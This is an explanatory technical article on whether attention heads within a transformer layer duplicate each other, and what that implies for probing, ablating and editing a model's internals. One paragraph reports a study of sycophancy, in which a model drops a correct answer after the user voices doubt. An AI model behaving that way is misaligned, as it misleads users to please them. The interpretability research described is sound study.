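# Whether attention heads in the same transformer layer carry redundant information, and what that means for editing a model's internals

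## What is an attention head, and what would make two heads redundant?

An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. While the model processes a word, each head selects earlier words in the text and copies information from them. A layer typically has a dozen or more heads, all working on the same input. Since about 2019, researchers have reported both that these heads largely duplicate one another and that they do distinct jobs. The question matters for editing a trained model's internals, because changing one head may have little effect if other heads in the layer supply the same information.

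Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied an error in Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 when given a question-and-answer prompt, but compared the numbers correctly when given a plainer prompt. Sandoval copied attention patterns in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one. Copying the patterns of any eight of the layer's sixteen even-numbered heads corrected the answer, but copying seven or fewer did not, and the odd-numbered heads never helped. Sandoval calls the sixteen "perfectly redundant and interchangeable". Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, report nearly the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. They measured how much each head adds to the score of the correct answer when the model must retrieve information from a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially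 and many were nearly inactive.

The decimal result warrants some caution because the repair worked on only one of the two number pairs that triggered the error, and the paper is inconsistent about how many heads the repair needs. According to the text, fewer than eight heads always fail, but according to a figure caption, single even-numbered heads succeed. Even if the result holds, the two findings are compatible. Sandoval tested whether one set of heads can stand in for another, while Tan and colleagues measured the size of each head's own contribution. A layer could have sixteen interchangeable heads for comparing decimals and still depend on three others for retrieval. "Redundant" covers both of these questions and at least two more, and telling them apart requires knowing what a head computes.

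### One attention layer, step by step

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer reads the current vector and adds its own result, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which earlier layers pass results to later ones. Each layer has an attention part, which contains the heads and moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which then works on each token separately.

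Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector of token $i$ as it enters the layer, and $d$ for its length. Head $h$ multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each of a much shorter length $d_h$:

$$q_i^h = x_i W_Q^h, \qquad k_i^h = x_i W_K^h, \qquad v_i^h = x_i W_V^h$$

(Modern models rescale $x_i$ first, a step known as layer normalisation. Every head in the layer gets the same rescaled vector, so the formulas leave the step out.) The head then takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$. Exponentiating the results and dividing by their total gives positive weights that sum to one:

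$$a_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

These weights are the head's attention pattern for token $i$, and they fix how much the head takes from each token. What it takes is the value vector. The head averages the values using the weights, and its output projection $W_O^h$ turns the short result into a vector of full length $d$:

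$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\, v_j^h, \qquad o_i^h = z_i^h W_O^h$$

Finally the layer adds the contributions of all $H$ heads to the stream:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^h$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same decomposition. In many other descriptions of the transformer, the $z$ vectors of all heads are instead joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation, since the large matrix can be cut into one block per head, which splits the product into a sum of one term per head.

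All heads in a layer receive the same vectors from the residual stream, and none has access to what the others compute. Removing one head therefore leaves the outputs of the others in that layer unchanged, and any compensation has to come from later in the model. Because the same information is available to every head, some resemblance between them is unsurprising.

The layer adds its heads' contributions together and later layers receive only the total, so removing a head subtracts one term from that total. In Llama 3.1 8B, each head writes into a space of at most 128 dimensions, and each layer has 32 heads. Together that makes 4,096 dimensions, the full width of the residual stream, so the heads can write in entirely separate directions, but they can also use the same ones. Although the contributions add up, their effects on the model's answer may not, because the later layers are nonlinear.

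### Heads that share keys and values

In the original design, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. To generate each new token, the model has to load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, which slows generation. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. In a large version of T5, a Google text model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score across tasks went from 47.2 to 47.1. Having all heads share a single key head and value head cut the time to 0.24 seconds but lowered the score to 46.6.

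Llama 3.1 8B uses this design. Each of its 32 layers has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own description of the family, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. When researchers count "heads" in such a model they usually mean query heads. Every query head keeps its own query matrix and its own output projection. One group's contribution to token $i$, adapted from *BELT* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, is

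$$\sum_{h \in \text{group}} \Big( \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\, x_j W_V \Big) W_O^h$$

with a single $W_V$ for all four heads. If two heads in a group happen to attend alike, their $z$ vectors are identical and only the output projections can set them apart.

So the architecture creates some overlap. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each head's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B over roughly 50,000 tokens and measured how the heads correlated. Correlation strength averaged 0.360 between heads that share keys and values, and 0.176 between other heads in the same layer. Before comparing heads, they removed the part of each head's signal that follows the size of the residual stream, because common input would otherwise inflate correlations within a layer, by orders of magnitude according to the paper.

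Sharing also limits how precisely one can intervene. A change to $W_V$ affects all four query heads in the group, while a change to one head's query matrix or output projection affects only that head. The method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) alters stored value vectors, and it alters them for the whole group even if only one query head attends to the wrong text. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which is about models that take both images and text, describes a narrower intervention that changes what one head reads without changing the keys the other three use.

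### Techniques for examining and changing heads

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal vectors without changing the model. In ablation, the researcher replaces a head's output and records how the model's behaviour changes. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output, or its output on another input. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that averages are less likely than zeros to produce activations that never occur in normal operation.

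Activation patching requires two runs of the model. In the version that Tan and colleagues describe, the first run uses a prompt that leads the model to the correct answer, and the second uses a minimally altered prompt that calls for a different answer. The researcher copies one head's output from the second run into the first, holds the other components at their original values, and measures how much the model's output shifts from the correct answer toward the alternative.

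Steering and weight editing aim to change the model. Steering changes activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, and the effect ends when the steering stops. A weight edit is a lasting change to chosen parameters, meant to alter one fact or behaviour without affecting others.

### Four senses of redundancy

Two heads overlap in attention pattern if they put similar weights on the same tokens. For example, both might put nearly all their weight on the word just before the current one. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) compared heads in BERT, an early language model from Google, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. It found that heads in the same layer were often fairly similar. The similarity may depend on depth, as *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026)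 reports that heads in middle layers are more distinct from their neighbours than heads in early and late layers. These comparisons use only the attention weights $a_{ij}^h$, so they don't measure what the heads copy or where they write it.

Overlap in activations means that one head's internal vectors can be computed from those of other heads. If head A's key matrix equals head B's times a fixed small matrix $C$, then A's keys equal B's keys times $C$ for every token, and storing both wastes memory. Real heads fit this only approximately. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted such maps in Llama-3.1 8B and recovered on average about 76% of the variance in a head's keys from five other heads. Two heads with closely related keys can still attend to different tokens, because attention patterns also depend on the queries.

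Two heads can also overlap in the information that can be read from their outputs. One probe might tell from the first head's output whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and another might do so just as accurately from the second head's output, even if the two vectors are very different. Neither probe shows that later layers use the information. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates "causally redundant" from "information redundant" heads because a head may be rich in information and have a negligible influence on the output. These labels identify heads that have little influence or carry little information, not heads that carry the same information as another head.

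Overlap in causal effect concerns what the model loses without a head. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) counts a head as redundant "given the rest of the model" if performance stays comparable without it, a standard that most heads in its tests met. A head can meet it because another head does the same job, or because it has no job on the task at hand, and removing heads one at a time does not distinguish these. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, therefore test replacement directly. They remove head $i$, rescale another head $j$ in the same layer by whatever factor helps most, and compute

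$$S_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with } i \text{ removed and } j \text{ rescaled}}{\text{change in output with } i \text{ removed}}$$

A value near 1 means that $j$ makes up for the loss almost completely, and a value near 0 that it hardly helps.

This measure gives the most direct evidence that heads can be redundant in one sense but not another. In a transformer for image recognition, Chen and colleagues ranked five candidate substitutes for each head they removed and found that similar heads did not make better substitutes. The rank correlation with $S$ was 0.0175 for similarity of attention patterns and 0.0087 for similarity in the direction of the heads' contributions. Two heads whose contributions were exactly parallel would be perfect substitutes by construction, so the contributions of real heads are presumably seldom close to parallel. The best substitute for a given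 head also varied between images, and the most common one was best on only about 31% of them. The correlations come from only twelve images, and language models may behave differently, but correlations this close to zero are a reason not to use similarity as a shortcut for measuring causal overlap.

### A layer with two heads

Suppose a layer has two heads that both attend entirely to the previous token. Whenever that token is a negation, each head adds one unit along the same direction $u$ of the residual stream. The heads have the same attention pattern and activations, and the same information can be read from each. After a negation, the total along $u$ is 2, and a later layer reverses the model's answer if this total exceeds some threshold.

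If the threshold is 0.5, either head can be removed without changing the answer, because the remaining unit is enough. Only removing both changes it. Kadem and Zheng warn about this situation, in which tests of single heads make both look unimportant. If the threshold is 1.5, removing either head changes the answer, so neither is dispensable, even though they are exact copies. Each can still substitute for the other, since doubling the surviving head's output would restore the answer. Only the later layer differs between the two cases. Sandoval's jump from failure with seven heads to success with eight resembles the effect of such a threshold.

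Attention patterns can mislead in a simpler way. Suppose both heads still attend to the previous token, but one of them records whether that token has a capital letter and writes this along a different direction $w$. The patterns still match perfectly, but this head doesn't help with negation. If no later layer reads $w$, the model can do without this head because its output is unused, even though the other head doesn't duplicate it.

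### What this means for a targeted change

If a few heads alone carry a behaviour, a small edit may be enough to remove it while leaving the rest of the model as it is. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, found that editing as few as 1% of heads, selected with their method, could suppress or enhance a chosen concept in a model's output. Other experiments also suggest that some small sets of heads cannot simply be replaced by others in the same layer. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), ablating five selected heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability) on a copying task, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, though part of the larger effect may reflect general disruption. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) patched heads one by one in several models. Most had almost no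 effect, and the largest drops came from a few heads in a single layer.

If several heads are interchangeable, disabling one may leave the behaviour intact, because the others still produce it. The editor then has to change more heads, and each of them may also serve purposes that the edit was meant to preserve. Even a successful edit can mislead the editor about where the model handles a behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) sampled 24 heads at random and searched for the best intervention on each one individually to make a model's answers more truthful. Five of them worked as well as an intervention on sixteen heads, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. An editor who tried only one of those five would quite possibly have been wrong about where the model handles truth.

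## Do heads in the same layer attend alike and compute similar vectors?

*What Does BERT Look At?* reports that heads in the same layer are often similar, based on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and a version of BERT with twelve layers of twelve heads. The researchers summed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair of heads over all tokens, then used the results to map the 144 heads in two dimensions. Heads from the same layer often lay close together on the map.

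Some of that resemblance comes from attention that has little effect. BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to these separators, and from layer 5 onward, small changes in that attention barely affected the model's predictions. The researchers suspected that a head attends to the separator when its own function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. In another head in the same layer, words such as "the" attend to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. If two heads like these both attend to the separator on most other words, they will score as similar on a measure averaged over all tokens, despite their different functions.

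Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Attention Redundancy*, compared all 144 of BERT's heads using seven distance measures. Heads in the same layer or in neighbouring layers were more alike than heads far apart, and further training on a specific task hardly changed this. Random sequences of tokens produced nearly the same pattern of similarities as real sentences. Random tokens have no grammar to analyse, so the similarity can't come only from heads performing the same linguistic function. Bian and colleagues suggest that the special tokens in every input may be responsible.

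Another possible cause was dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and so might encourage duplicate heads. Bian and colleagues trained models with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. By one measure, heads became almost steadily more alike as the rate rose, but by another their similarity rose, fell and rose again. They also tried pruning all but one head from each group of similar heads. On most tasks they could remove 75% to 85% of heads and lose less than 5% in performance. However, they trained each pruned model on the task afterwards, and the remaining heads could have learned new functions then, so the result doesn't show that the removed heads were duplicates in the original model.

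Heads in different layers can also attend alike. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, matched each head in a 24-layer BERT with its closest counterpart in the previous layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-matched heads had a similarity of about 0.8 and the worst-matched less than 0.5. Similarity was lower in a model trained on random data, which suggests that heads learn from natural text to attend alike.

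More recent models show comparable overlap. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most heads in Google's Gemma-3-4B attend mainly to the first token or along the diagonal (each token to itself), and that they tend to keep their pattern whatever the input. These heads attend alike, but they may not do any useful work in common. *ProxyAttn* (2025) speeds up the reading of long texts by estimating which parts matter. In a Llama model, a single proxy head could make this estimate for all 32 heads, while a Qwen model needed about four. The estimate covers stretches of text rather than individual tokens, so the heads could still differ considerably.

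### Depth and retraining

For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, published in February 2026, the researchers trained small GPT-like models of 26 architectures, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained 24 of the architectures 50 times each from different random starting points, and the two largest five times each. To compare two heads on a prompt, they flattened each head's attention matrix $A_h(p)$ into one long vector and took the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A head's "commonness" is its average similarity to the $H$ heads of its layer over a set $P$ of 100 prompts:

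$$\text{commonness}(h) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

Middle-layer heads were the most distinct by this measure. Its absolute values are somewhat high for two reasons. The sum includes each head's similarity to itself, which is always 1, so a layer of eight heads can't score below 0.125 even if its heads have nothing in common. The first token can attend only to itself, so that part of the attention matrix is the same for every head. Neither effect is likely to explain the difference between layers.

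In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between each head and its closest match in the same layer of the retrained models fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. This partly reflects how similar the heads within each layer are to one another. If all heads in a layer look alike, almost any head in the retrained layer will be a good match, whereas a distinctive head has a good match only if the retrained layer contains a head like it. An editor who finds an important head in the middle of one model may therefore find no close equivalent after retraining.

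Differences between retrainings don't seem to reflect different abilities. Adding weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable but barely changed the models' prediction error. The residual stream also varied less between retrainings than the heads did, although the researchers used a different similarity measure for it. Apparently, the same work can be split among heads in several ways with much the same total result. Unstable heads can still be important. Towards the later layers, removing an unstable head tended to do more damage than removing a stable one from the same layer, though these correlations were small and noisy.

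### Predicting one head's vectors from another's

Two heads can compute related vectors even if their attention patterns differ. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (March 2026), the researchers tested for this with regression. They ran 150 passages of web text, about 30,000 tokens, through Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B, and recorded the query, key and value vectors of every head. For each target head $t$ and each reference head $r$ in the same or an earlier layer, they fitted the matrix $C$ that best predicts the target's vectors from the reference's. For keys the prediction is

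$$\hat{k}_i^{\,t} = k_i^{\,r}\, C$$

$R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the prediction captures. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The researchers then took the references that had scored highest on their own, joined their vectors end to end, and fitted a new map from the combined vector to the target. For keys in Llama-3.1 8B, three references gave an average $R^2$ of 0.71, not far below the 0.76 from five. On school mathematics problems, the median $R^2$ with five references was about 0.85.

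The results for a single reference are inconsistent. In the main analysis of head pairs, the median $R^2$ is 0.57, and 75% of pairs exceed 0.5. In a comparison with an untrained copy of the model, the trained model's median is about 0.50, and only about half of the pairs exceed 0.5. Both results are for keys in Llama-3.1 8B on the same collection of web text. An appendix reports averages of 0.25 to 0.29 for pairs grouped by the distance between their layers. These must be different pairs from those in the main analysis, whose average must be at least 0.375 if 75% of them exceed 0.5. The typical value for one reference is therefore uncertain, but all of these figures are far above the untrained model's average of less than 0.05.

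To save memory, the researchers stored the keys and values of only half the heads and used the maps to reconstruct the rest as needed. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1 8B (from 55.7% to 45.8%). On a set of mathematics tests, Llama lost 2.0 points when they reconstructed only keys, 4.3 with only values, and 6.7 with both. The reconstructed vectors therefore preserve much of the models' accuracy, but they are not equivalent to the originals.

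One reason may be that $R^2$ measures variance rather than importance. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) reports that, at almost every layer, disturbing a small set of directions in a model's internal vectors harmed its predictions orders of magnitude more than disturbing the rest. The study did not examine keys specifically, but if keys are similar, a map that misses a quarter of their variance could lose much more or much less than a quarter of what the model's predictions depend on.

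### Does the overlap come from the heads or from their input?

Two heads' keys can be related because their key matrices are related, or because their shared input vectors vary along only a few directions. In the second case, one head's keys would be predictable from the other's even if the heads had learned nothing in common.

The study's theorem concerns an untrained layer. Let $A$ and $B$ be the key matrices of two heads, each with $m$ rows and $k$ columns ($k \le m/2$) of independent, normally distributed random entries. Let the input $x$ vary equally in all $m$ directions. Then for some constant $c > 0$, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-cm}$,

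$$\min_C \; \mathbb{E}_x \left\| xAC - xB \right\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,(m-k)$$

The total variance of the second head's keys is about $mk$, so the theorem guarantees that the best map misses nearly half of it when $k$ is small relative to $m$. The proof also gives a more useful estimate. The first head's keys depend on only $k$ of the $m$ input directions, and no choice of $C$ can restore the others. On average, those $k$ directions account for a share $k/m$ of the second head's variance, and with $n$ reference heads the share is $nk/m$. In Llama-3.1 8B, $k$ is 128 and $m$ is 4,096, so one untrained head should predict about 3% of another's variance, which is consistent with the measured average of less than 5%. Five untrained heads should predict about 16%, so the baseline for the trained model's 0.76 is 0.16 rather than zero.

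Training clearly changes the key matrices. The researchers followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and calculated an "overlap dimension" for each layer:

$$\mathrm{OD} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \operatorname{rank}\!\left(W_K^h\right) - \operatorname{rank}\!\left(\left[W_K^1, \ldots, W_K^H\right]\right)$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads. The overlap between a layer's key matrices is the sum of their ranks minus their joint rank, which is the rank of all the matrices placed side by side. If two heads read 128 directions each and share 28, their ranks add up to 256, the joint rank is 228, and the overlap is 28. After 100 training steps, the heads in each layer shared fewer than five directions. The overlap then grew steeply between key matrices and more slowly between query matrices, while the researchers described the value matrices as staying "nearly orthogonal".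 The measure doesn't establish this, because two heads that read almost, but not exactly, the same directions have an overlap of zero.

Early in training, almost every head's best single predictor was in a different layer, as expected, since most of the candidates are in other layers. By 50,000 to 100,000 steps, the best predictor was more often in the same layer. This is consistent with heads in a layer learning related key matrices.

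However, training also changes the input. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes an untrained residual stream as having no preferred directions, which is close to what the theorem assumes. In trained models, a few directions dominate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) summarises earlier work that found this unevenness first in word vectors and then throughout the layers of BERT and GPT-2. If the input varied evenly over only $r$ directions, the estimate above would become $nk/r$. With $r = 256$, one head with random weights would predict half the variance of another. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can't separate the two explanations, because both the matrices and the input differ. Passing a trained model's residual stream through random key matrices would be a better control.

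A head's keys and values are both linear functions of the same input, so a concentrated input should make both predictable. Values became more predictable with each added reference, although the overlap between value matrices barely grew. The input probably accounts for much of that improvement, but it can't easily explain why keys are safer to reconstruct than values. This difference is indirect evidence that the key matrices themselves are related.

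Fitting the maps on one kind of text and using them on another gives a further test. If two matrices satisfy $AC = B$, the same $C$ works for any text. A map that relies on a concentrated input works only if the new text varies in the same directions. The researchers fitted maps on mathematics, programming or psychology questions and tested Llama-3.1 8B on programming problems, where the original model solved 58.4%:

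| Half of the heads reconstructed | Maps fitted on mathematics | Maps fitted on programming | Maps fitted on psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 51.8% | 45.7% | 46.3% |
| Values only | 42.7% | 49.4% | 35.4% |
| Keys and values | 20.1% | 39.6% | 12.8% |

Fitting the maps on programming text helped with values but not with keys, and when the researchers reconstructed both, the choice of text mattered a great deal. This is roughly what one would expect if keys are predictable largely because of the matrices and values largely because of the input, though a single programming test is limited evidence.

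Work on compressing stored keys also suggests that the input is only part of the explanation. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) found in *ShadowKV* that keys in Llama-3.1-8B, before the model adds position information, vary in far fewer directions than the layer's input, its values or the key weights. Those directions differ between texts but stay largely the same as one text continues. A key matrix therefore seems to pick out some of the directions in which the layer's input varies most for a given text. Heads whose matrices pick out the same directions will have related keys, so the similarity depends on both the matrices and the input.

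An $R^2$ of 0.76 from five reference heads is weaker evidence of redundancy than it sounds. Llama-3.1 8B has only eight key heads per layer, so if all five references came from the target's own layer, they would be five of the other seven heads. The map would use 640 numbers per token to predict 128 and still leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained. Some references may also come from earlier layers, in which case the score doesn't measure overlap within a layer. The result shows that a layer's keys carry less information than the same number of independent keys would, but not that an editor could treat any one head as a copy of another.

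### Why similar keys can lead to different outputs

Suppose that head B's keys are exactly head A's keys times $C$. When B processes token $i$, its score for token $j$ (before scaling) is

$$q_i^B \cdot \left(k_j^A C\right) = \left(q_i^B C^{\top}\right) \cdot k_j^A$$

So B attends as A would if A's query were $q_i^B C^{\top}$. The two patterns will match if that vector is close to A's actual query, but nothing about the keys guarantees this. For example, suppose both heads give two tokens the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but A's query is $(5, 0)$ and B's is $(0, 5)$. A then puts about 97% of its attention on the first token, and B puts about 97% on the second.

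In grouped-query attention, query heads in the same group share keys, so a regression between their keys would give an $R^2$ of exactly 1. Yet Li and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the sizes of these heads' contributions.

Heads can also differ in their values, which appear to be more varied than keys. *SD-Cache* (2026) measured how many directions capture 90% of the variance within a single head of Qwen3-4B, where each vector has 128 dimensions. Keys needed 43 directions and values 77, compared with 103 for random vectors. *Loki* (2024) offers the intuitive explanation that queries and keys only produce one score for each pair of tokens, while values carry the content the head passes on.

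The evidence on values is mixed. *Effectively Compress KV Heads for LLM* (2024) reports that the combined stored vectors of all heads in a LLaMA2-7B layer can lose most of their directions and still keep most of their "energy" (the sum of the singular values, which measure how much the vectors extend in each direction). *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) reviews several compression studies and finds that they agree keys are compressible, but that their results for values conflict and seem to depend on the model and the method. For someone editing a model, values matter more than keys in one respect, because a head can output only what its values contain.

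Comparing outputs directly avoids some of these problems. In most layers of Qwen3-1.7B, Tan and colleagues found at least one pair of heads with nearly perpendicular outputs. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, found heads with similar outputs in a much smaller physics model. They trained a transformer with 1.3 million parameters and sixteen heads to recognise sprays of particles, called jets, that come from top quarks, then averaged the output of each of six important heads over 3,000 jets. The averages for two heads in the first layer had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Those for three heads in the second layer had similarities of 0.81, 0.90 and 0.95 with one another, which Rai and Ganguly took as a sign that the three heads play redundant roles.

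Two heads could have nearly parallel average outputs and still respond to quite different features of a jet. Each head's output has a constant part, the same for every jet, and a part that changes from jet to jet. Only the changing part can help tell jets apart, and averaging removes most of it.

Rai and Ganguly also removed pairs of heads, and reported that removing two similar heads together did much less damage than the sum of removing each alone. For the same-layer pairs, though, the numbers look like an error. In all four pairs, the reported damage from removing both heads equals the damage from removing just one of them, to within rounding. For the two most similar heads, the reported sums imply that removing each alone lowers the model's score by about 1.50 and 0.74, while removing both lowers it by 0.738. It would be odd for removing both to do half as much damage as removing the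 more important one. The procedure most likely removed only one head, so these results are not evidence of redundancy.

Another experiment by Rai and Ganguly counts against the idea that similar heads are redundant. They disabled all sixteen heads, restored the six important ones one at a time, and measured the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of another kind. Restoring one of the two most similar heads when the other was already active raised this probability from 0.909 to 0.947, the largest gain from any head after the first.

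## What does it show when probes succeed at many heads in a layer?

Researchers use probes to test whether heads carry the same information about a particular property, since comparing keys or outputs shows only how similar the heads are. Probes on every head in a layer can distinguish true statements from false ones about equally well simply because the heads all read the same residual stream. Equal scores therefore don't show that the heads are interchangeable or that an editor could pick any one of them.

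### One probe per head

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to find heads in Meta's LLaMA-7B whose outputs distinguish true answers from false ones. They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and ran each pair through the model. At the last token they recorded each head's vector $z^h$, which has 128 numbers, before the output projection. For each head they then fitted a weight vector $\theta^h$ of the same length, so that

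$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\theta^h \cdot z^h)}$$

matched the labels of four fifths of the pairs as closely as possible. The head's score is the probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this procedure gives 1,024 scores. Researchers usually draw them as a grid with one row per layer and one coloured cell per head. The grid shows at what depth the property is readable and how much the heads within each layer vary. Li and colleagues sorted each row by accuracy, which makes the grid easier to read but turns even random variation into a smooth gradient.

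The scores also need a suitable baseline. Li and colleagues use 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, but the questions have on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56% of the time. With roughly 1,180 test pairs, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points. The best of 1,024 uninformative heads would probably score 4 or 5 points above the baseline by chance, so a score of 60% is weak evidence that a head is informative.

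### How much do scores differ within a layer?

Li and colleagues found that probes on many heads in each layer of LLaMA-7B did no better than chance, while a few did much better. The best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy, far more than luck could explain.

Wang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B in *IDEEA* (September 2026). Most heads scored near 50%, and the high scores were concentrated in a band of middle layers. The pattern was much the same on training and held-out data, so it isn't an accident of one test set. They say the heads they select for steering rarely lie in the same layer, but this can't be true of all their settings. They tried selecting up to 96 heads, three times the number in a layer, and 96 heads spread over 32 layers must put at least three in some layer. The best layers therefore contain several informative heads, though far from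 all the heads in those layers are informative.

The same contrast appears with sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user expresses doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream recognised these cases with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, but probes on individual heads scored high for only a small set, mostly in the middle layers. Probe accuracy varied even more across the heads of Llama-3.2-3B. Part of the residual stream's high score may come from wording, since a model that gives in tends to apologise.

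A chance-level score doesn't prove that a head lacks the information, because a different type of probe may find it. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) probed the heads of LLaMA-2-7B with a small neural network instead of a linear probe. Accuracy rose most in the first six layers, and information about truthfulness seemed to be spread over many more heads than linear probes had indicated. The paper's plot makes the spread look more even than it is, because it smooths the scores between neighbouring heads. The order of heads in this model is arbitrary, so the smoothing blends the scores of heads that have no particular connection.

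Few studies report nearly equal scores within a layer, and *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the clearest numbers. They trained probes on individual heads to predict whether a statement is false and measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random false statement above a random true one (0.5 is chance). In three models, the standard deviation of AUROC across a layer's heads was less than 8% of the mean, and a randomly chosen head scored close to the best one.

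That limit is fairly loose. With a mean AUROC of 0.80, it allows a standard deviation of up to 0.064, enough to put the best of 32 heads around 0.93. The scores also come from the data used to fit the probes, which makes weak heads look better than they are. An unregularised linear probe with 128 inputs and 1,000 training examples would reach about 0.71 on its own training data even if the head carried no information. Guo and colleagues regularised their probes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

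### Equal scores from heads with random weights

An invented example shows how a shared input alone can produce nearly equal scores. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the averages for true and false statements lie 8 standard deviations apart along a single direction. The noise is normally distributed and equally large in every direction. For two equally common classes whose averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the best linear probe has accuracy $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best probe on the whole stream therefore has accuracy $\Phi(4)$, or about 99.997%.

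Now take a head that attends only to the current token and whose value matrix consists of random numbers. It reads 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, so on average it keeps 128/4,096, or 1/32, of the squared distance between the classes:

$$d_{\text{head}}^2 \approx 8^2 \times \frac{1}{32} = 2, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right) \approx 76\%$$

Some random heads capture a little more of the relevant direction than others, but with 128 dimensions these differences largely average out, and the standard deviation of accuracy between heads is only about 1.4 points. Every head in the layer would therefore score close to 76%, even though training has given none of them a role in handling truth. Their AUROC would average about 0.84 and vary by about 2% of the mean, well within the limit that Guo and colleagues report.

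A few directions dominate real residual streams, so 76% is not a prediction for any actual model. As with keys, passing a trained model's residual stream through random matrices would give a more realistic baseline. If probes scored no higher and no more evenly on the real heads than on the random ones, there would be no reason to attribute the probes' success to the heads themselves.

Random heads of this kind would all score above chance, so they don't fully explain the maps from LLaMA-7B and Llama 2 7B. Trained heads can leave a property out of their output. For example, a head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token produces much the same output whatever the statement is.

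### Separating differences between layers from differences between heads

Let $a_{lh}$ be the accuracy for head $h$ in layer $l$, $\bar a_l$ the average for that layer, and $\bar a$ the average for the whole model. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the variance of the scores splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}(a_{lh}-\bar a)^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}(\bar a_l-\bar a)^2}_{\text{between layers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}(a_{lh}-\bar a_l)^2}_{\text{within layers}}$$

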